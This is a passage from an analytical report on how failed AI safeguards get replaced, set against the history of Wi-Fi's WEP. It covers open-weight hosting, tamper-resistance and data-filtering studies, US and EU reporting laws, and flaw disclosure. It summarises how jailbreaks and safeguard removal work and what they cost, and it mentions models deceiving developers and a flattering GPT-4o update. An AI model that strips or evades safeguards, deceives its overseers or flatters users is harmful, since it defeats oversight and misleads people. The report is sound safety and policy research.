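Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages on its own cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so Anthropic's dates don't apply there.

Open-weight models have many more hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that routes them to competing hosts. Of 29 hosts, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The hosts add different safety software, so one might block a request that another answers, even though both advertise the same model. DeepSeek can change the safeguards only on its own service.

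Older versions were also still popular. Among the 16 model families that Li and colleagues compared, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32% of requests, and their successor V3.2 received 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B stayed in use after newer Qwen models appeared. Li and colleagues suggest that customers keep a version once they have tested it and adjusted their instructions to suit it. Their figures cover one service at one point in time, so they don't show how quickly customers were moving to newer versions.

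This kind of delay is easier to deal with than WEP's, because nobody could have contacted every owner of a WEP access point. If researchers found a serious flaw in DeepSeek-V3, they could warn the 23 companies offering the model, and each could add a classifier or withdraw it.

Some companies buy or download a classifier separately from the model. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mistral can publish a better version, but each company that uses Shieldstral in a product has to install the new version and check that it doesn't block too much. There seem to be no public figures on how quickly companies do this.

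Models built into devices depend on software updates, as did the Wi-Fi equipment that could run TKIP. Such models could become numerous. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier (listed in *Open-weight models*).

### Downloaded copies

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, held 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). A repository is a folder with a model's files, and many contain altered versions of someone else's model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models, which people and programs had downloaded 2.04 billion times by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier.

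Downloads are a poor measure of how many copies are in use. Automated tests may inflate the total by downloading the same model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and run it on thousands of machines. Private copies can't be surveyed the way Wi-Fi networks can, because they don't broadcast anything.

The best evidence that old models persist comes from Meta's Llama. Meta released few new models in the year before March 2026, yet Llama's total downloads rose from about 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million by March. About a tenth of the new altered models on Hugging Face were still based on Llama. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, Llama's share of open-model use fell from 37% to zero in the year to January 2026. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used models, so the zero means that no Llama model was among them.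 Still, the figures suggest that customers of hosted services had largely stopped using Llama, while people who worked with the weights directly had not.

A developer can't upgrade copies of a model that people have downloaded, because the model is a set of files that runs without contacting the developer. When the developer releases a new version, people have to find and install it themselves.

A fix has to go through more steps to reach altered copies of a model. Suppose a developer publishes a safer model. Someone who trained the old one to answer legal questions has to repeat that training, someone else has to convert the result for laptops, and an app maker has to adopt it. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 80% and 70% (invented figures), the fix has a 28% chance of reaching the app (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7). Casper and colleagues note that these chains often cross national borders and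 make it hard to establish who is responsible for harm. Researchers are developing ways to tell from the weights which model a copy came from. This could help find copies with a known flaw, but only if someone can examine their weights.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Users can leave out a classifier published alongside an open-weight model, and the model works just as well without it. Refusal training comes with every copy, but users can remove that too. Developers have used tamper-resistant training to try to prevent this. In one version, they simulate removal attempts during training and adjust the model until it withstands them.

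This has not worked well so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added protection. They greatly weakened the safeguards of every model while keeping most of its general ability. All 21 then scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and outside tests. Inventors often report that their defences withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Few developers publish such tests before a release. Casper and colleagues knew of them for only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

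### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove dangerous biology material.

Their filter has two stages. Software first looks for documents that contain at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training data. A classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage. These documents made up about 8% of the main training data, and many were harmless.

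The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model doesn't see the choices together. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

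The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the best of the earlier defences, which matters because many users train a model for their own work without meaning to weaken its safeguards.

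Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train these models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do this much training could probably afford more. They think finding good training text may be the harder part. The questions and documents they used had cost another group over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

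Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second defence helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood every attack.
- It seems to work for specialised knowledge and much less well for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than others.
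- Some dangerous knowledge is also useful. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attacking computers from defending them.
- Results on larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to use filtering on gpt-oss was ineffective, though details of how developers filter seem to matter a great deal.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with any model already released. Like WPA2, it is a design change that protects only new products. But owners of old Wi-Fi equipment usually wanted the better protection, while someone who plans to misuse an old model has good reason to keep it.

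A developer can't correct the weights after publishing them, so its last chance to find and fix a fault is before release. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, for instance to a limited group of testers first. Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers during this period, but users would have to wait for data to go back and forth, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part.

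### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models, so the fact that nobody can update them matters more than it would if they were years behind.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
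| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that such models released in most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reached the same result for GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills and judged its overall ability similar to that of a hosted model from December 2025.

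These estimates depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 sets of test questions, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public sets but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for public questions.

Measuring the gap between open-weight and hosted models in months can also hide a difference in reliability. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best hosted models succeeded in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no staff or software trying to stop the attack, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

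Even so, a few months is shorter than the life of many hosted versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 ten months later. By then, anyone could have downloaded a permanent copy of a model with about the same ability.

The leading open-weight models also start with weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in cyberattacks and sensitive biology, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cybersecurity test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

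AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but fixing software flaws in that time helps only if users install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the updates.

### The case for open weights

The permanence that makes open-weight models hard to repair is also one of their main benefits. AISI notes that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that users run themselves, and that private data can stay on site. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's users lost access for 19 days. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have depended on that decision. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models forces people to switch and prevents researchers from repeating earlier studies.

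Users with the weights can also inspect a model's safeguards and improve them without waiting for the developer. A company can train a model to refuse more, add a classifier suited to its own customers, and replace that classifier as soon as a better one appears. Outsiders can test the developer's claims too. Hossain and colleagues were able to test five protected models because the inventors had published the weights, and they found the models easier to weaken than hoped. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models partly so that others could study them.

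Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change their methods within a week and a hospital can't change its own that quickly.

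Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different users. An organisation that wants good safeguards benefits from controlling the weights, and may even get those safeguards sooner than a provider's customers would. But that control offers no protection against someone who downloads the same model to cause harm, because that person chooses which safeguards to run.

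## Who can require a failed AI safeguard to be replaced?

The US export-control order of June 2026 made Anthropic deal with a disputed jailbreak within weeks. But export controls are meant to restrict who can receive a technology, and no published rule set how serious a jailbreak had to be before Anthropic had to act, or how soon it had to do so.

Other authorities can enforce rules specifically for AI companies. Most of these rules require a company to report harm after it happens but set no deadline for repairing the safeguard that failed.

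### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced. Article 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of these models to assess and reduce such risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A company whose safeguard against biological misuse had plainly failed would struggle to show that it was reducing the risk. The Act therefore implies a duty to repair the safeguard, but it sets no specific deadline.

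The European Commission can make this duty more specific. Article 93 lets it request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Of the powers over developers covered here, this one comes closest to a power to order a replacement. Under the original timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

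A Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company following the Code meets the matching parts of the Act, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

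The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's timetable. A company has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. It sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the cause and any corrective action.

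All of these deadlines are for reports. A company that took 300 days to replace a safeguard would send about ten updates and could still meet every deadline, although the Commission might well step in much sooner.

The timetable also applies only if someone has come to harm, or if there is good reason to suspect it. The European Commission's draft guidance for other AI systems (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain kinds of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or is reasonably suspected of it. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak before anyone misuses it, the safeguard has failed, but there has probably been no serious incident.

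### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law covers a model trained with less computing, however capable it is.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York requires a report within 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

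The text published by the New York State Senate lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. One such risk is expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
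- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

California's criteria are the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone meets none of them. Only the last criterion requires no injury or damage, and it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a user who tricks the model. Under a similar rule in August 2001, a Wi-Fi manufacturer would not have had to report that researchers could recover WEP keys.

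Neither law sets a deadline for repairs. California's legislators chose a light approach. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, and as relying on transparency to keep developers accountable.

Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In New York, the framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents. A company that breaks its own framework violates the New York law, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

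This gives a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company committed in its framework to replacing a failed safeguard within 30 days or withdrawing the model, missing that deadline could lead to a fine. But the company writes the framework, so it can leave the deadline out. It can also weaken the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A million-dollar fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

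The RAISE Act will allow New York's Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations, which Davis Polk counts among the main differences from California's law. The department might try to use such regulations to set a deadline for repairing failed safeguards, but it is uncertain whether its power extends that far, because the Act is mostly about disclosure.

Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September, three senators were negotiating a federal bill that would let the government block the release of a model judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would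 also cover a model whose safeguards failed after release. If it didn't, it would resemble the Wi-Fi certification rules, which applied only to new products.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer report a failed safeguard? | Must it repair one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | After a serious incident, without undue delay | Implied by the duty to reduce risk; no fixed date |
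| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | After known or suspected harm, within 2 to 15 days | Must report corrective action; reporting timetable sets no repair date |
| California SB 53 | In force | After a critical safety incident, within 15 days (24 hours if danger is imminent) | Only if its own framework promises to |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | After a critical safety incident, within 72 hours (24 hours if danger is imminent) | Only if its own framework promises to |
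| Paris Call | Voluntary | No firm duty | No |

### The Paris Call

The last row covers a declaration that governments and companies signed at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine countries and nine companies as signers, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives the count as six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

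On alerts, the Call is broader than the laws. It covers serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A severe jailbreak could count as such a signal before anyone used it. But the signers only "recognize the value" of sharing this information, and agree to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing it would help.

Developers made a firmer promise to build ways to shut down models they control. This would let a company stop a hosted model while it replaced a safeguard. The Call doesn't specify when a company must use the shutdown, and it sets no shared risk limit that would require one. Signers also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but didn't agree on a response.

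The signers publicly promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. If an authority later adopted a repair deadline, that promise would already cover it.

### What companies promise on their own

Companies' own promises are equally vague about dates. For example, Anthropic promises immediate temporary measures only for the most severe jailbreaks. Such a promise is easier to enforce if it appears in the framework that state law requires than in a blog post.

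Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty gives researchers a reason to tell the company first, but doesn't oblige the company to repair anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its main programme, and directs reports about harmful content to other channels. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore have to work out which kind of flaw it is before knowing where to report it.

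The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A company could learn this way about a jailbreak found in a competitor's model. But members share the information privately, so outsiders can't easily check how many jailbreaks they pass on or how quickly anyone acts. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

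### Who hears about a jailbreak that works on several models?

A person who finds such a jailbreak usually has to report it to each affected company separately. Longpre and colleagues counted 7 questions on OpenAI's security form and 53 on the form used by MITRE, an American research organisation that tracks attacks on AI systems. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they examined accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know the reporting channels existed, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

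State reporting laws don't ensure that when one developer reports a flaw, others with the same flaw learn of it. New York's office can share incident reports with other government bodies, but the law doesn't provide for sending them to other developers. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office's annual summaries, which begin in 2028, will be anonymised.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a reporter can fill in one form and send it to several recipients. The process works as follows:

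1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence.
2. The form then asks only the questions that fit the case. Six are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read.
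4. It suggests recipients, such as the affected developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The reporter chooses which of them receive it.

Developers told the researchers that a model's name alone is often not enough to act on. People can reach Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, and each route may have different safeguards. A useful report therefore includes the version and the service the reporter used.

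*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a related approach, in which organisations subscribe to reports on the subjects they care about. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. This would suit open-weight models particularly well, because many companies can host the same model. The 23 companies that hosted DeepSeek's models in late 2025 could all have subscribed to reports about them, and a researcher would not have needed to find each company separately.

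These proposals aim to get reports to the right people, who could still ignore them. FLARE-AI is also new. Its designers consulted 49 experts, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but nobody has yet measured whether it speeds up repairs.

### Does publicity help attackers?

Reports of unrepaired flaws can help attackers, and a jailbreak is especially easy to reuse if it is just a piece of text. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of such reports would attract attackers. Their system therefore stores no reports by default, and the reporter creates the file without uploading it.

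Publishing an attack can help attackers, but secrecy can let known flaws persist, and WEP's history has evidence for both views. Public programs for recovering keys let people with little expertise break into networks. But AT&T kept its own program secret, which barely delayed the public ones, and the flaw that Bittau and colleagues reported privately in 2003 was still there three years later.

Whether to publish a jailbreak or keep it secret depends on how many people would misuse it and how long the company would take to repair it. If *a* people misuse it each day and the repair takes *t* days, the total is *a* × *t* person-days of misuse. Suppose that 10 people know a secret jailbreak and 200 would use a published one, and that the repair takes 120 days if nobody is pressing the company and 18 days if publication is certain. These figures are invented except for the 18 days, which is the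 longest that Anthropic can have taken to repair the Amazon jailbreak.

| What the researcher does | People misusing it each day | Days until repair | Days of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells only the company, with no deadline | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Publishes the details at once | 200 | 18 | 3,600 |
| Tells the company and publishes after 30 days | 10 | 18 | 180 |

Immediate publication would be better than secrecy here only if the company finished the repair in under six days. A private report with a publication date is far better than either, as long as the company meets the date. If the repair took 40 days, the total would be 2,300, with 300 in the first 30 days and 2,000 in the next ten, which is worse than secrecy. The researcher would then have a good reason to grant a short extension.

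Longpre and colleagues don't specify how long such a delay should be, but they suggest that policymakers weigh researchers' incentives against the risk of harm. Published repair times for hosted models suggest weeks rather than many months. No delay is long enough for downloaded copies, because the developer can't repair them.

Researchers can show that a safeguard is weak without publishing every way to break it. FAR.AI published how much it cost to break each model's safeguards but held back some of the attacks. Customers could see which models were weak, and the companies had a public reason to improve them. Partial disclosure is probably the best course when nobody can repair the flaw itself, since the model's hosts can still add a classifier once they know they need one.

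### Companies that use someone else's model

So far, these rules and promises mostly concern developers. Deployers, the companies that put a developer's model into their own products, can also keep an outdated safeguard. A retailer might run a chatbot on an open-weight model and keep using a two-year-old classifier after the classifier's maker has published a better one.

California's and New York's laws don't apply to this retailer, because they cover companies that train the largest models. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system is dangerous. These duties were due to begin later than those for general-purpose models, and an ordinary shopping chatbot would usually not count as high-risk.

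National regulators in the EU have a more direct power under Article 79 of the AI Act. If a regulator finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the companies responsible, including deployers, to correct or withdraw the system within at most 15 working days. But the regulator has to investigate each system first, and an old classifier isn't illegal just because a better one exists.

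American authorities can act after a failed safeguard has led to harm. The attorneys general who settled with TJX made it replace any WEP left in its stores, and they didn't need a law about wireless encryption. They could seek similar terms from a company whose outdated AI safeguard had let criminals harm its customers. But the TJX settlement bound only one retailer and came after the theft.

The payment-card companies could set a deadline for every shop to stop using WEP because shops couldn't take cards without them. Some AI companies have similar influence over their customers. A provider can shut down an old version of a hosted model, and a cloud company could require an up-to-date classifier as a condition of hosting. Neither can do much about a deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. An insurer or a large customer could refuse to do business with that deployer until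 it updated its safeguards, but only if they could find out which safeguards the deployer was using.

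## Where does the wireless comparison fail?

Researchers have compared AI safeguards with several other parts of computer security, but apparently nobody has published a comparison with WEP. The closest is the January 2025 paper by Williams-King and colleagues, who draw six lessons from the history of computer security. Two of those lessons apply directly to replacing a broken design.

Programs written in languages such as C can treat data as commands, which lets attackers insert their own. After decades of repairs, errors in how programs handle memory still account for about 70% of the security flaws reported each year. Some researchers think the lasting fix is to use a language in which programmers can't make the mistake. A language model has a similar weakness, because it receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream.

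The designers of the system that routes traffic across the internet added security late, and a full redesign would now cost too much. The practical answer is to add a secure layer on top. Many owners of WEP networks did the same by running a VPN, and AI companies do something similar when they put a classifier around a model.

Williams-King and colleagues also give the cost of a much more careful approach. Professional software typically has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, to reduce that to 0.01 errors per 1,000 lines in one program of 400,000 lines. The program should therefore have about 4 errors instead of 6,000 to 20,000.

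All six lessons are about building or testing a system, rather than getting a better defence to people who already have the old one. WEP's history is most useful for planning that kind of upgrade, but AI differs from Wi-Fi in ways that could make the comparison misleading.

### WPA2's cryptography had a security argument

Engineers who wanted to replace WEP could use AES, a cipher that specialists had publicly tried and failed to break for several years. With a 128-bit key, AES has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so a computer testing a trillion every second would need about 11 billion billion years to try them all. Cryptographers can also often prove that a protocol is secure if the cipher inside it is.

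Nobody has an argument like this for an AI safeguard. The evidence is that testers tried to get past it and failed, which supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final version of Anthropic's newer classifiers. By this formula, as many as one attempt in 66,000 might still produce a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's software ran several hundred thousand prompts in a single study, so that rate isn't very reassuring. The formula also assumes that attackers will try the same kinds of things as the testers did, but a good attacker will try different ones.

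But cryptographic arguments have gaps too. In 2017 two researchers published KRACK, an attack on the messages WPA2 devices exchange to agree on a key. According to their abstract, which Schneier quotes in *New KRACK Attack Against Wi-Fi Encryption*, this exchange had gone 14 years without an attack and even had a security proof. The proof correctly showed that the key stayed secret, but it didn't cover what happens if a device installs the same key twice.

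No one has proved that AES is unbreakable either. People trust it because so many have failed to break it, and that trust can be misplaced. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each company had found mathematical flaws that had always been present in cryptography the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026).

Confidence in both ciphers and AI safeguards depends on failed attacks, but the evidence for a cipher is much better. AES is public and hasn't changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then still counts in its favour. A provider may retrain a classifier several times a year, and each new version needs fresh testing. Outsiders also usually can't examine how the classifier works. An AI company that adopts a better design can't expect it to stay secure for twenty years, as the designers of WPA2 reasonably could with AES.

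### A provider can change every copy it hosts

The provider of a hosted model doesn't have to wait for millions of owners to act, so WEP's twenty-year decline is, by itself, a poor guide to how long it takes to replace a broken safeguard in a hosted model.

However, central control doesn't guarantee a fast upgrade. TJX owned its stores and could have ordered them all to drop WEP on the same day. The switch still took at least 15 months, and managers discussed putting off some of the expense. An AI company may also be tempted to delay if a better classifier costs more to run or annoys paying customers.

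Central control also spreads mistakes. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering went out to users the same way a good update would have. A faulty batch of routers, by contrast, affects only the people who buy them.

Some people choose downloaded models for their lack of safeguards and don't want an upgrade. Upgrading safeguards is therefore easier for hosted models than replacing WEP was, but probably harder for downloaded ones.

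### The attacker chooses the model

If three of four shops on a street replace WEP, those three are safer whatever the fourth does. But if three of four AI companies improve their safeguards, someone looking for dangerous help can still go to the fourth.

Let *b* be the cost of getting past a model's safeguards. For a task that requires a certain level of ability, the attacker pays

cost = the lowest *b* among all models with enough ability

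FAR.AI estimated that Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break, that Gemini 3.1 Pro came next at under $300, and that the other two probably cost over $14,000 each. If all four could do the attacker's task and the cost of breaking Grok were raised to $14,000 by its developer, three of the models would be well protected, but the attacker could still break Gemini for under $300. The attacker's cost would reach $14,000 only when Gemini's developer did the same.

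The weakest model may even come from a company whose other models are well protected. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse, while its reasoning model o3 did well. Sometimes the same attack works on many models, so attackers don't need to pick a weak one. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by phrasing requests as poetry, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). In this respect the models were more like WEP devices, which had the same faults whoever made them.

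Open-weight models add a time limit. Once anyone can download a model that is good enough for the task, the lowest cost falls to almost nothing and stays there. Suppose that this happens *W* days after a hosted model of the same ability comes out, that the hosted model's safeguard fails on day *d*, and that the repair takes *t* days. The repair then helps for

*W* − *d* − *t* days

AISI's estimate for cybersecurity was four to seven months. If *W* is 180 days and the safeguard fails on day 30, a repair that takes 18 days is useful for 132 days. A repair that takes 120 days is useful for only 30, and one that takes 150 is useless against an attacker willing to switch. Replacing WEP late was still worthwhile for the owner who did it, but replacing an AI safeguard late might protect hardly anyone from this kind of attacker.

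A good objection to this argument is that many people who misuse AI probably don't look for the weakest model. Imagine 1,000 would-be misusers, of whom 900 try only the model they already use and 100 look for the weakest one. If no model had good safeguards, all 1,000 would succeed. If 95% of the models in use had safeguards that stopped everyone who encountered them, 45 of the 900 would succeed, along with all 100 of the others, for a total of 145. Raising the share to 99% would reduce the total only to 109. Upgrading most models can therefore prevent much casual misuse, but determined attackers could still use the few that remain unprotected.

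Running a large open-weight model also takes equipment and some skill, and such a model may be less reliable, as Kimi K3 was in NIST's simulated network attack.

Weak Wi-Fi security, like weak AI safeguards, can harm people who had no say in it, as the TJX breach harmed cardholders and banks. A thief who will take anyone's card numbers can also pick the shop with the weakest protection. But that thief can't use one shop's network to reach the customers of every other shop, whereas a single unprotected AI model can help with attacks on people anywhere, including those who use only the best-protected models.

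### Encryption has an exact goal

Cryptographers can define what they want from encryption. In one standard test, an attacker chooses two messages of the same length, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss:

Pr(correct guess) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is far too small to be useful. WEP fails because a repeated keystream lets an attacker tell the messages apart. Two cryptographers who disagreed about WEP could have settled the matter with this test.

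No test of an answer alone can show whether giving it is harmful, because the same answer can be harmless to give to one person and dangerous to give to another. Suppose 1,000 people ask an identical question about a virus and three of them want to build a weapon. A safeguard based only on the question must either help those three or refuse the other 997. Retraining can't change this. The provider would need to know more about who is asking, for example by verifying that someone works in a laboratory.

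WPA2 gave better protection to everyone whose equipment could run it, and the main objections were cost and compatibility. A stricter AI safeguard, however, takes something away from honest users, so some of them have good reason to oppose it. Williams-King and colleagues hope developers will eventually be able to prove that a proposed action is safe, but they acknowledge that the important concepts, such as what people intend, are hard to express mathematically.

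WEP's goal wasn't entirely exact either. WEP stands for Wired Equivalent Privacy, but nobody had specified how hard it is to tap a cable. Manufacturers could therefore argue in 2001 that an attack taking several hours was acceptable. When Ferguson designed Michael, he had to decide how long a forger should have to wait, and he chose about a year.

AI companies can likewise define parts of their goal more precisely. The "constitution" behind Anthropic's classifiers lists what to block and what to allow. People may disagree about whether a model should answer a general question about viruses, but hardly anyone would defend giving a stranger full instructions for making a nerve agent. An industry rule on when to replace a safeguard would be more likely to work if it covered a short list of such clear cases than if it covered harmful help in general.

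### Models are replaced faster than routers

The hosted versions listed earlier have shutdown dates 13 to 29 months after release, whereas a few networks still used WEP after 25 years. If each new model comes with better safeguards, ordinary turnover could remove bad safeguards from hosted services within about two years, without any deadline for replacing them.

This argument doesn't work for downloaded copies, which have no shutdown date. It also assumes that a new model doesn't have the old one's fault. The phrase that overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's models worked for 22 months, longer than Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5 was available. Similarly, people bought plenty of new Wi-Fi routers after 2004, but manufacturers kept including WEP, so a new router could run the old scheme. The important measure is how long the design stays in new products, and there is little public information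 about that for AI safeguards.

Rapid turnover also creates work, because every new model needs its safeguards tested again. A more capable model can make an old weakness more dangerous, whereas a router that replaces a five-year-old one does much the same job.

### A flaw that software could fix

KRACK may be a better guide than WEP to how a provider or device maker repairs a safeguard. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced this attack on WPA2 in October 2017. An attacker could interfere with the messages that set up a connection and make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the device's packet counter, so the device repeated keystreams, as WEP devices had. The flaw was in the WPA2 standard, and nearly every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some version of the attack.

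The fix made devices install each key only once. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *How will vulnerabilities in existing devices be fixed?* describes it as a straightforward software update, which major companies had already begun to distribute. Updated devices could still connect to devices without the update, so a shop could update its laptops one at a time. During the move away from WEP, a single old scanner could keep a whole shop on the broken standard. The Alliance also began testing for the flaw before certifying new products.

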